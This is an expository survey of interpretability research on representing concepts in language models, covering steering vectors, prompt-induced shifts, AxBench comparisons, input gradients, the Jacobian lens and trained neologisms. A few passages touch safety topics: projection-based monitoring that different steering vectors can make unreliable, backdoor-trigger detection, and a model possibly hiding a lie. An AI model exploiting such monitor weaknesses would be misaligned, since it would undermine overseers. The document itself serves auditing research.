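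One study computed steering vectors from seven types of prompt, which varied in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples, or the answer itself. On average, vectors from every type steered the model as intended, and no type was clearly best. But on about a third of the test questions, the vector pushed the model toward the wrong answer. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, and at 50% the vector was as likely to push the model toward the wrong answer as the right one.

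Vectors computed from the same questions with different types of prompt had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, since two vectors from the same type of prompt had a cosine above 0.99 given a few hundred examples. Still, the different vectors tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. The longer account, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), reports that they agreed much less within a dataset. Two vectors for the same behavior could have similar average effects but backfire on different questions.

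Two measurements on the training examples predicted which datasets would steer well. One is how far apart the activations for the two answers lie along $v$, relative to their spread. The other is how well the individual differences agree. Let $\Delta_i$ be the activation with the matching answer minus the activation with the other answer for question $i$, so that $v$ is the average of the $\Delta_i$. If the differences are $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, their average $(3, 0)$ is close to both. If they are $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$, most of each cancels out, and the average $(1, 0)$ resembles neither. The ratio

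$$\frac{\text{average of } \lVert \Delta_i \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

measures this cancellation. It is 1 when all the differences are identical, and in the two examples it is 1.05 and 3.16. In Braun's data it was near 2 for the datasets that steered best and above 4 for those that steered worst. For the latter, there may be no single direction to find, and better prompts wouldn't help.

Billa's predictor instead applies the model's final conversion from activations to words at an earlier layer and measures how often the correct next word ranks first. Across 24 simple concepts in five models, the best layer's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Part of this correlation follows from the method, since Billa measures steering success by the probability of one particular word. In two of the smaller models, the correlation dropped to about 0.5 once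 Billa left out concepts with near-zero accuracy. It is still unknown whether the method works for a trait like honesty, which no single word expresses.

### Many vectors with one effect

Suppose a vector passes all these tests. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that its success still can't show that this vector, and not some other, is the model's representation of the concept. For small changes, the logits $o$ respond to steering approximately linearly:

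$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v,$$

where $J$, the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. If $n$ is a vector with $Jn = 0$, then

$$J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv,$$

so $v$ and $v + n$ have the same effect. Any multiple of $n$ would do as well, which gives infinitely many vectors that no behavioral test could tell apart. As a toy case, let the output depend only on the first of two activation numbers. Then $v = (3, 0)$ and $v + n = (3, 5)$ steer identically, although their cosine is only 0.51.

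A defender of the interventional view could accept all of this and say that the concept is the effect $Jv$, which every vector in the family produces. The argument counts only against the further claim that $v$ itself represents honesty.

It also has two gaps. First, $J$ has a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every number in the activation. This gives it many more rows than columns, so there may be no $n$ for which $Jn$ is exactly zero. Second, $J$ changes with the prompt. If only the first number has no effect on the output for one prompt, and only the second has no effect for another, then no single $n$ leaves both outputs unchanged, and a researcher could tell the vectors apart by testing more prompts.

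Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They added random vectors perpendicular to the steering vector $v$ and compared classifier scores for the resulting text with scores for text steered by $v$ alone. The average gap was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the 0.2 that they treat as negligible. They also compared $v$ with the direction in which the activations varied most. Its cosine with $v$ ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the gaps in the scores stayed below 0.27. Two vectors that both had very little effect would also give a small gap, so these comparisons are most informative for traits where steering clearly worked.

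The logits support the theory less well. If the perpendicular vectors satisfied $Jn = 0$, adding them would leave the logits almost unchanged. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added perpendicular vectors as long as $v$, the logits moved between 54% and 105% as far as $v$ itself had moved them. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that this shift was only 0.47 to 0.73 times the distance between the logits under $v$ and under an unrelated random vector. But a random vector of the same length lies about $\sqrt{2}$ times as far from $v$ as $v + n$ does, so a model equally sensitive in every direction would give a ratio of about 0.71. Qwen's ratios were roughly that for every trait, and Llama's were lower.

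Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not directly verify that their estimated null space matches the Jacobian's. They estimated it from how activations varied over 200 prompts, but a direction in which activations rarely vary can still have a large effect when used for steering. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can't span more than 200 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so at least 95% of the space would show no variation in any model of that size. They also list as limitations the small number of models and traits, the restriction to middle layers, and the untested possibility that extra requirements, such as sparsity, would single out one vector.

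The experiments therefore support a weaker claim than the theorem, namely that many different vectors get about the same trait score. Braun and colleagues' seven types of prompt are also evidence for this, without any assumption about Jacobians. Even the weaker claim is enough to cause problems when someone validates a vector by steering and then uses it to monitor a model through the projection $h \cdot v$. In the toy case, the activations $(2, 7)$ and $(2, -7)$ both score 6 along $(3, 0)$. Along $(3, 5)$, which steers in exactly the same way, they score 41 and −29.

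## The concept as what a word or instruction changes in the output

If many vectors have the same effect on a model's text, a researcher can treat the effect itself as the concept instead of looking for the right vector. On a purely behavioral view, what a model means by "fair" is how its output changes when "fair" is in the prompt. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein held that in most cases a word's meaning is its use, and people judge whether a child has understood "fair" by how the child uses the word. The approach suits language models particularly well because they learn words by predicting how people use them. *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (2023) applies the idea by representing a sentence's meaning as the distribution of its possible continuations.

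The behavioral view also has practical advantages. An auditor needs only the model's replies, so the method works on commercial models whose weights are secret. Prompting also keeps the model in its normal operating range, because the model computes every activation itself from ordinary text. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) points out that strong steering can take a model outside that range.

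### Measuring the shift

Let $x$ be a question, let $w_1, \dots, w_K$ be different wordings of an instruction that names the concept, and let $s(y)$ score how much of the concept a reply $y$ shows. The prompt-induced shift for that question is

$$\Delta(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\,s(y) \mid w_k, x\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,s(y) \mid x\,]\Big),$$

which the researcher estimates by sampling replies and then averages over many questions. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024) uses a profile of several scores at once, and defines a model's steerability as how far a prompt can pull this profile away from the unprompted one.

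Suppose a model divides a bonus between two workers, one of whom worked twice as many hours. Without an instruction, it splits the money equally 40% of the time and otherwise pays by the hour. "Be fair" raises the share of equal splits to 70%, "Please be fair to both of them" raises it to 60%, and "Make sure the division is fair" lowers it to 35%. The shifts are +30, +20 and −5 points, with an average of +15. Someone who tried only the first wording would report twice the average effect. Someone who tried only the last would conclude that, for this model, fairness means paying by the hour. (Another option is to train a new input vector for the concept, a learned word embedding, instead of choosing among existing words.)

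The score $s$ requires someone to decide in advance what counts as fair. A divergence between the two output distributions avoids this. One of the simplest is the total variation distance,

$$D_k(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \big|\, p(y \mid w_k, x) - p(y \mid x) \,\big|,$$

which in the example is 30, 20 and 5 points, or about 18 on average. But a divergence gives only the size of a change. An instruction to answer in French would produce an enormous one, so the researcher has to compare "be fair" with unrelated instructions.

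A shift near zero is ambiguous under either measure. The model may have ignored the word, or it may already have been as fair as the score allows, a ceiling that Zeng and colleagues encountered when they steered models toward empathy. Prompting the model to be unfair helps distinguish the two cases, because a model that understands the word should then become less fair.

### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with many other methods for detecting a concept in a text and for steering a model to express it. The study covered two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer from a public list of sparse autoencoder features. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them replies that another model had written to include the concept and half ordinary replies without it. The detection test also included harder negative examples,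 which used a related word in a different sense.

For steering, the model answered ten everyday instructions per concept. A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), how relevant it was to the instruction ($r$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f},$$

or zero if any rating is zero. A reply rated 2, 2 and 0 therefore gets nothing, and a vector can't score well by filling fluent text with an irrelevant topic. Wu and colleagues chose each vector's strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. The table gives averages over the four layers.

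| Method | How it works | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Instruction written by another model | 0.929 (by a separate judge model) | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trained edit to the activations in a few dimensions | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Retrains all the weights | – | 0.676 (2B model only) |
| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction trained to detect and steer together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
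| Mean difference | As defined earlier | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, by label | Feature whose description names the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, by AUROC | Feature that best separates the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | Main direction among differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | Main direction of variation among positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
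| Linear probe | Weight vector of a classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | Vector trained to make the positive replies likelier | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Bag of words | Classifier that counts words | 0.914 | – |
| Integrated gradients | Attributes a classifier's score to tokens | 0.426 | – |
| Input × gradient | The same, with a simpler formula | 0.246 | – |

Prompting steered the models best on average, and its lead was larger in the larger model. On the 2B model, it scored 0.698 and 0.731 on the two sets of concepts, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 and 0.509. On the 9B model, prompting scored above 1.07 on both sets, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 and 0.401. Detection scores did not predict steering scores well, as the linear probe's two scores show.

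Unlike the other detection scores, the one for prompting comes from a separate judge model that read the text and rated the concept, so it is not evidence about what Gemma represents or how Gemma uses the word. The word counter's score of 0.914 suggests that most of the concepts could be detected from vocabulary alone. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their list leans toward individual words and misses more abstract concepts. One of their examples is the Golden Gate Bridge, and mentioning a bridge in a reply is much simpler than making the reply fair, so AxBench is only indirect evidence about values.

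### What has changed since early 2025

Prompting no longer has the highest AxBench score. In *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026), a steering method trained to imitate prompts outscored prompting by 1.120 to 1.075 on one set of concepts for the 9B model, and by 0.871 to 0.731 on one set for the 2B model. The gains came from expressing the concept more strongly, and the 2B model's replies became noticeably less relevant to the instruction. In *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), sparse autoencoder features selected with labeled data improved on the earlier sparse autoencoder result and came close to LoRA, but still scored below prompting.

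In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects of such gains. They ran 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and tracked changes in knowledge, mathematics, safety, bias, fluency and other areas. Every activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had larger combined side effects. In one test on the 2B model, prompting raised the concept rating by 0.96 points out of 2 and lowered relevance by 0.11. The method of Heyman and Vandeputte raised the concept rating by 1.31 but lowered relevance by 0.48. The mean difference raised the concept rating by only 0.31 and lowered relevance by 0.27.

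This is good evidence for the argument about the normal operating range, although the combined measure gives equal weight to eleven quite different side effects. The results also depend a lot on how the instruction is worded. When Yang and colleagues replaced the instructions a language model had written for each concept with one fixed template, the gain fell to 0.77 and the loss of relevance rose to 0.30.

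Prompting has a much larger advantage over steering when the target is specific. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested personality, sentiment and features of language at three levels of detail. For autonomy, the broadest target was to express autonomy, the next was to express it through self-directed choices, and the narrowest was to use the phrase "self-authored". On Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored around 3 out of 4 at every level, while the score for steering with the mean-difference vector fell from 2.76 at the broadest level to 0.07 at the narrowest. At the broadest level, steering sometimes beat prompting.

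Steering can now do better than prompting for truthfulness, personality traits and emotions. Xenos and colleagues start from an average difference in activations and keep only the part along which the target concept varies more than other concepts do. In three models, this method did worse than prompting on AxBench and better on the other three benchmarks. On Gemma-2-9B, asking for truthfulness lowered the combined score for truthful and informative answers from 79.5 to 71.9 out of 100, while steering raised it to 92.2. The comparison favored steering somewhat, because the researchers tuned its strength and two other settings for each concept, whereas the prompt was a short instruction.

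An instruction's effect can also fade over a conversation. In 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were fluent and on-concept fell from 91% to 71% under a system prompt, and from 93% to 80% under the steering method of Xenos and colleagues. Measurements on single replies may therefore overstate the effect of the same words in a long conversation.

### What an instruction does to the activations

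The behavioral definition doesn't depend on what happens inside the model, but examining the model's activations shows how prompting relates to steering. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave models the same texts or images under two different instructions. One dataset had 1,920 short stories covering eight topics and eight emotions. They presented each story once with "What topic is this text about?" and once with "What emotion does this text express?" They recorded the activation at the last input token both times and looked for one rule that would turn every story's activation under the topic question into its activation under the emotion question.

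They tried five kinds of rule, each more flexible than the one before. Here $x$ is the activation under the first question, written as a row of numbers, and everything else is fitted and stays the same for every story:

1. A shift, $x + b$.
2. A rotation or reflection $Q$ with uniform scaling, $b + c\,(x - a)Q$.
3. A rotation or reflection, followed by a separate scaling of each axis, $b + (x - a)QD$, where $D$ is diagonal.
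4. An affine map, $b + (x - a)M$, where $M$ can be any matrix and each output number can mix all the input numbers.
5. A nonlinear map, for which they used a small neural network.

The best-fitting shift is the mean difference between the activations under the two questions, so applying it is ordinary steering.

Across three language models, three models that also take images, and six datasets, the shift accounted for the largest share of the change in activations. This seems to favor steering vectors. However, a shift moves all the stories together and leaves the distances between them alone, since

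$$(x_i + b) - (x_j + b) = x_i - x_j .$$

The instructions did change those distances. Under the emotion question, stories with the same emotion formed tighter groups. In a toy version, the first number represents topic and the second represents emotion. Under the topic question, a joyful career story is at $(4, 1)$, a joyful travel story at $(0, 1)$ and a sad career story at $(4, 0)$, so the two career stories are close together. Under the emotion question, the three move to $(1, 4)$, $(0, 4)$ and $(1, 0)$, so the two joyful stories are close together. Dividing the first number by four and multiplying the second by four produces this change, which adding the same vector to every point cannot do. In a real model, topic and emotion may not line up with separate axes, in which case the rule has to mix the numbers.

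Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested this by running the model under the first instruction, replacing the activation at one layer with its transformed version, and checking whether the model now answered the second question. Shifting the activation by a single vector improved the answers substantially, and each more flexible rule improved them further. The affine map was the first to nearly recover the arrangement of activations that the second instruction produces, and the nonlinear map added less. A single added vector therefore captures only part of what an instruction does. It may capture more of an instruction like "be fair", which asks for a trait, whereas the instructions in these experiments changed which question the model was answering. The fitted maps were at least largely stable when the second instruction was reworded.

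### A different strength at each token

Heyman and Vandeputte studied instructions that do ask for traits, such as sycophancy. They had a model write a reply under the instruction, then ran the same reply through the model without it and subtracted the activations at each token $i$:

$$\Delta_i = h_i^{\text{with}} - h_i^{\text{without}} .$$

With an instruction, $\Delta_i$ was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector would keep it the same at every token. It was largest at sentence boundaries and at branching points, where the reply could turn sycophantic or not.

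Their method imitates this by letting the activation set the strength of the push:

$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha\,\lambda(h_i)\,v, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b) .$$

The function $\lambda$ is a small probe, so the method combines reading with steering. In the most faithful version, training adjusts $w$, $b$ and $v$ until the edited activations match the ones under the instruction. Wherever $\lambda$ is above zero, and with activations written as columns, the formula becomes

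$$h' = (I + \alpha\, v w^{\top})\,h + \alpha b\, v ,$$

which is a simple affine map. This fits well with the decomposition by Cheng and Kriegeskorte, even though the two experiments measured different things.

In three small models, Heyman and Vandeputte compared trait scores for evil, sycophancy and hallucination at the level of coherence that prompting achieved. Prompting averaged 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6 out of 100. Their method, which varies the steering strength, averaged 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9 when applied at every layer, while an ordinary mean difference at one layer scored about 30. The varying strength can't explain all of this gain, because constant vectors trained the same way at every layer did nearly as well. Varying the strength made a clearer difference when they steered at only one layer.

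Activation steering imitated prompting less well for instructions about format. Gemma-2-9B followed these instructions 85.7% of the time with a prompt and at most 71.9% with steering. Some of these instructions contain a number, such as how many sections to write, which a fixed vector cannot supply. For several others, training hardly brought the activations closer to the prompted ones, which suggests that one direction per layer is not enough.

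Different wordings of an instruction also have different effects inside the model. In Llama-3.2-3B, from layer 10 onward, the activations under a given sycophancy instruction were closer to the trained imitation than to the activations under an equivalent instruction. This is compatible with defining the concept by the output, as long as the replies agree, but it is harder to reconcile with the idea that "be sycophantic" produces a single internal state.

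### Willingness and role-play

The main objection to the behavioral definition is that the change a prompt produces depends on the model's willingness and capacity for role-play as well as on the concept. When Zeng and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b for examples of evil behavior, it refused. The prompt-induced shift for "be evil" would be close to zero, yet the model must have recognized something about the request to refuse it. The shift can just as easily overstate the concept, because companies train chat models to do what the prompt asks. Jørgensen and Hansen remark that prompting can seem an unfair baseline for this reason. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* measures how far a prompt can get a model to take on a persona. However, a model may write like a fair-minded judge when instructed to and stop once the instruction is gone.

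The role-play half of the objection is easier to answer. An actor who convincingly plays a fair judge in cases the script doesn't cover has to know what fairness is, regardless of how the actor behaves offstage. So a large shift in the model's output is evidence that the model has the concept, whether or not it shows the value unprompted.

Refusal is a harder problem for this definition, because a model may understand "evil" and still refuse to write anything evil. A defender of the definition can reply that using a word includes describing and judging as well as obeying. The same model may still pick the more evil of two replies, or predict what a villain would do next. If "evil" changes its output sharply in those tasks but hardly at all when it is asked to write something evil, unwillingness explains the difference better than ignorance does. But the concept is then a pattern across many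 tasks, so researchers have to choose the tasks and can't report a single number. A model that concealed its understanding in all of them would lack the concept by this definition, even if a probe could read it from the activations.

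## The concept as a gradient or a learned input embedding

Prompt experiments can only compare wordings that someone thought to try. But a model first converts words into vectors, which can change by any amount in any direction. The gradient of a concept score with respect to these input embeddings covers all small changes at once and shows which direction would raise the score fastest.

### Differentiating a concept score

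Let $e_1, \dots, e_n$ be the embeddings of the input tokens, and let $s$ be a number that measures how much of the concept the model represents or expresses. The gradient for token $k$ is

$$g_k = \frac{\partial s}{\partial e_k},$$

a vector with as many entries as the embedding. Each entry is the rate at which $s$ changes as the matching entry of $e_k$ grows. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains neural networks, computes the gradients for all tokens in one backward pass through the model. For a small change $\delta$ to the embedding,

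$$s(e_k + \delta) \approx s(e_k) + g_k \cdot \delta .$$

A small change of fixed length to token $k$'s embedding raises the score most when it points in the direction of $g_k$, the gradient of the score with respect to that embedding. The length of $g_k$ measures how sensitive the score is to the token. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) uses this length as one sign that an attacker has trained a classifier to respond to the token as a hidden trigger.

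The same formula estimates the effect of replacing token $k$ with another word $w$, as $(e_w - e_k) \cdot g_k$. Suppose the gradient at the word "fine" is $(2, -1)$, and the embeddings are $(1, 1)$ for "fine", $(2, 0)$ for "candid" and $(0, 2)$ for "pleasant". Then "candid" should raise the score by 3 and "pleasant" should lower it by 3. But replacing a word rarely makes only a small change to the embedding, so the researcher has to check the estimate by running the model on the new prompt.

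The gradient inherits its definition of the concept from $s$. A behavioral score might be the total probability of words associated with the concept. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) builds such a word list automatically, with weight 1 for every token that appears in replies with the concept but never in neutral replies, and weight 0 for the rest. A representational score might be the projection $v \cdot h$ of an activation on a probe direction. If the output score is a function $f(h)$ of the same activation, the chain rule gives

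$$g_k^{\text{probe}} = \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial e_k}\right)^{\!\top} v, \qquad g_k^{\text{output}} = \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial e_k}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_h f .$$

The two gradients are guaranteed to point the same way only if $v$ points the same way as $\nabla_h f$, the direction in which changing the activation most increases the output. If the probe's score depends only on the first of two activation numbers and the output depends only on the second, the input change that most raises the score may not affect the output.

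*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports this kind of split in two models, though for internal components instead of input embeddings. The experiment traced a probe's score and an output logit back to the components that contributed to each. Disabling the components that mattered only for the logit changed the model's answer every time and barely affected the probe's score. Disabling those that mattered only for the probe's score left the answer unchanged in three of four settings and changed it a quarter of the time in the fourth.

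### When a strong concept has a flat slope

Many scores end in the S-shaped function from the formula for logistic regression, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Its slope is

$$\sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)\,\big(1 - \sigma(z)\big),$$

which is 0.25 at $z = 0$ and about 0.018 at $z = 4$. Suppose a text is so clearly honest that $z = 4$ and the probe gives honesty a probability of 0.98. Its gradient will be about 14 times smaller than that of a borderline text whose words affect $z$ equally. Someone who took a small gradient to mean that the words were unimportant would conclude that honest wording hardly matters, even if removing it all would lower the probability to 0.5. This problem, called saturation, resembles the ceiling that Zeng and colleagues met in steering.

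Differentiating $z$ instead of $\sigma(z)$ removes the effect of this last step, but functions inside the model, such as the softmax in attention, also flatten out. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, averages the slope along a path from a neutral input to the real one. If $z$ rises steadily from 0 to 4 along the path, the average slope is $(0.982 - 0.5)/4$, or about 0.12. That makes the concept look more important, but the method may still detect it poorly. On AxBench, integrated gradients and the simpler input × gradient method both did worse than guessing.

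Researchers had already combined probes with gradients in image classifiers. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, which they find by training a linear probe to separate activations for, say, striped images from activations for random ones. They then compute how quickly the "zebra" logit rises as activations move along the probe's direction, and measure the concept's importance by the share of zebra pictures for which the logit rises at all.

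Also in 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's decision. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim recall that neither people nor standard measures could tell some maps of a trained network from maps of an untrained one. They suggest that the measures might fail to detect concepts the network has. Either way, a map that looks sensible to a person is weak evidence about what the network learned.

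A gradient alone identifies which small changes would affect the score for a given prompt. It may also not be specific to the concept. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) steered two small models with token gradients and got effects about ten times as large as with sparse autoencoder directions. However, a target feature's gradient had less effect than the gradients of features with unrelated meanings.

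### Averaging the slope over many contexts

A gradient from one prompt mixes what an activation generally does with what it happens to do there. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, separate the two by averaging. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts at an intermediate layer instead of the input embeddings and differentiates the whole final activation instead of a single score. For layer $\ell$ it computes

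$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{average}_{x,\; i \le j}\; \frac{\partial\, h_L^{(j)}(x)}{\partial\, h_\ell^{(i)}(x)} .$$

In this formula, $x$ is a passage of text, $L$ is the final layer, $i$ is the position of the intermediate activation, and $j$ is the same position or any later one. The average runs over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. To read an activation $h$, the researcher multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and applies the model's usual output step:

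$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, h)\big).$$

Here $W_U$ has one row per token in the vocabulary, and "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before computing its logits. The result is a ranked list of the tokens that this activation would, on average over contexts, make the model more likely to output now or later.

Averaging the gradient over contexts helps because it can cancel effects that depend on the context. Suppose the "honest" logit has the derivative $(2, 3)$ with respect to an activation in one context and $(2, -3)$ in another. The average is $(2, 0)$, which keeps only the effect that holds in both contexts.

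*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that the lens gives every vocabulary token $w$ its own direction $v_w$, and that the token's score is the projection $v_w \cdot h$ up to a scaling factor. Each direction therefore works as a probe that requires no labeled examples. Its definition is behavioral because it depends on how the activation affects the model's words. The direction locates a general disposition to say a particular word.

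Two older methods also turn intermediate activations into words. The logit lens, which Billa's steering predictor relies on, applies the output step directly, as if $J_\ell$ were the identity. This works in late layers but becomes unreliable in earlier ones, where the model uses different directions for the same content. The tuned lens trains a linear map at each layer to match the model's final prediction, so the map can use anything that correlates with that prediction.

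The model answered one question using Mars and its color as intermediate steps. The tuned lens gave the answer, "red", from 38% of the way through the layers onward, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but produced unrelated word fragments before 58%. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three methods on six sets of prompts for which they knew an unstated intermediate step. The Jacobian lens recovered these steps best on every set, even when the researchers averaged over only ten passages to compute it. Through most of the network, it was also the worst of the three at predicting the next token, so a lens that predicts the output well may not show how the model reached it.

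### Swapping and removing words inside the model

Because the lens averages and linearizes, its directions might not be the ones the model uses on a particular prompt. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by exchanging one word for another inside an activation. They put the two lens directions in a matrix $V = [v_a \;\, v_b]$ and found the amounts $c$ of each that best reproduce $h$. They then swapped the two amounts to get $c'$ and wrote the result back:

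$$h' = h + V(c' - c).$$

If the directions are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, the activation $(5, 1, 7)$ becomes $(1, 5, 7)$. The part of the activation outside the plane of the two directions stays the same.

One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, the swap produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate words took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model used the intermediate step before it had computed the answer, and that the swap's effect did not come merely from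 a trace of "8" in the "spider" direction.

A second experiment compared the lens with ordinary mean differences. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations over prompts that implied the same intermediate concept and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split each resulting vector into a part that 25 lens directions could reproduce, which typically accounted for 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as intended on 61% of the questions. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on only 6% when they stopped the remainder from changing the lens part in later layers. So most of a mean-difference vector can have very little effect on this kind of reasoning, even if it helps a probe tell concepts apart.

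Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position, except any for words the model was about to output. When they did this over a wide range of layers, performance fell to near zero on two-step reasoning but barely changed on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions about facts.

For anyone auditing values, the most important result is that the direction for naming a language did not control which language the model wrote. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. The model then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The same pattern held across eight passages. If values work the same way, a model's word for honesty could be separate from its tendency to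 be honest, and the lens would show only the word.

### What the lens leaves out

The lens has one direction per token, but many concepts have no single-token name. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* works on extending the lens to phrases, as do Gurnee and colleagues. A single token can also have several meanings. "Fair" can describe a decision, a complexion or the weather, and all of its uses contribute to one average direction.

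A list of words also doesn't show how they relate. "User", "lie" and "detect" could mean that the model suspects the user of lying or that it expects the user to catch a lie of its own. Some readouts make no sense to people. In roughly the first third of the layers, nearly all readouts are noise, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether those layers hold nothing the model could put into words or hold such content but the lens misses it.

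Averaging over later positions creates another ambiguity, because a word can rank highly either as the likely next token or as a concept that will matter later. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the lens mathematically and splits its output into these two parts. This split made the lens noticeably better at recovering the correct intermediate concepts.

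Anthropic, which developed the lens, also published commentaries on it by outside researchers (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One commentary, by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on a model with public weights, so those findings are not unique to Claude.

### Training a new word

Instead of averaging gradients, a researcher can follow one to the end. The gradient gives the best direction for a first small step, but the slope changes after that step, so the researcher recomputes it and steps again. In practice this means adding a new token to the vocabulary, putting it in a prompt such as "Give me a ___ answer", and training only its embedding $e$, with every other number in the model frozen. The simplest version repeats the update

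$$e \leftarrow e - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}, \qquad L = -\log p(y \mid x, e),$$

where $x$ is the rest of the prompt, $y$ is a reply that shows the concept, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Since $-L$ is an output score, each step follows the input-embedding gradient of a behavioral definition.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim call such a word a neologism. An older technique, soft prompting, also trains input vectors, but adds them to the start of every prompt. People can use a neologism in ordinary sentences, negate it or combine it with other words. Adding a neologism to the model doesn't change its responses to prompts that don't contain the word.

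Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also used the method to learn a concept from a model. They had a Gemma model score its own replies, then trained a new word on its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies to each question. The model wrote effusively when asked for an "extremely good" recipe, with the new word in place of "good". It refused when asked for one that was "extremely not good", and refusals were often its lowest-scoring replies. Over 50 samples of each, its scores averaged 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5. The difference is small, but the experiment shows how a learned word might refer to a value the model already applies instead of one the researcher supplies.

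Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on Gemma-3-4B-IT with seven simple concepts. For each one, a stronger model answered 700 questions three times in the desired style, such as flattering the user or giving wrong answers. They trained the word to make these replies more likely and the model's usual replies less likely, which worked better than the simple loss above. They then measured how much of the gap between the model's usual replies and the training examples the word closed on 100 new questions:

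$$\frac{\text{score with the word} - \text{usual score}}{\text{score of the training examples} - \text{usual score}} .$$

Flattery, for instance, averaged 1.6 out of 10 in the usual replies and 8.5 in the training examples. The table also shows how well the model's own explanations of each word worked as a substitute for that word.

| Concept | Learned word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
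|---|---|---|---|
| Long reply | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short reply | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On five of these concepts, the learned words closed about 100% of the gap, compared with 46% when the same model was shown ten examples in the prompt. On five AxBench concepts, the learned words scored between 1.54 and 1.91 out of 2, close to the scores for prompts that described the concept in full.

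A word trained with one phrasing of a request didn't always carry over to others. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues found that such words closed 75% of the gap when the request was reworded and 52% when it asked for two concepts at once. Training also tended to make the embeddings unusually long, outside the range of ordinary words. Using more phrasings and penalizing length raised the result for reworded requests to 105%, but the result for two concepts only to 54%.

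This method finds an input that produces the concept. Training adjusts the embedding until the desired replies become likely, so it may avoid the refusals that make the results of a prompt like "be evil" hard to interpret. Success shows that the frozen model can produce the behavior, but doesn't show that any ordinary prompt would elicit it. Like a mean difference, the learned embedding also captures whatever else the training replies have in common.

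### Asking the model what the word means

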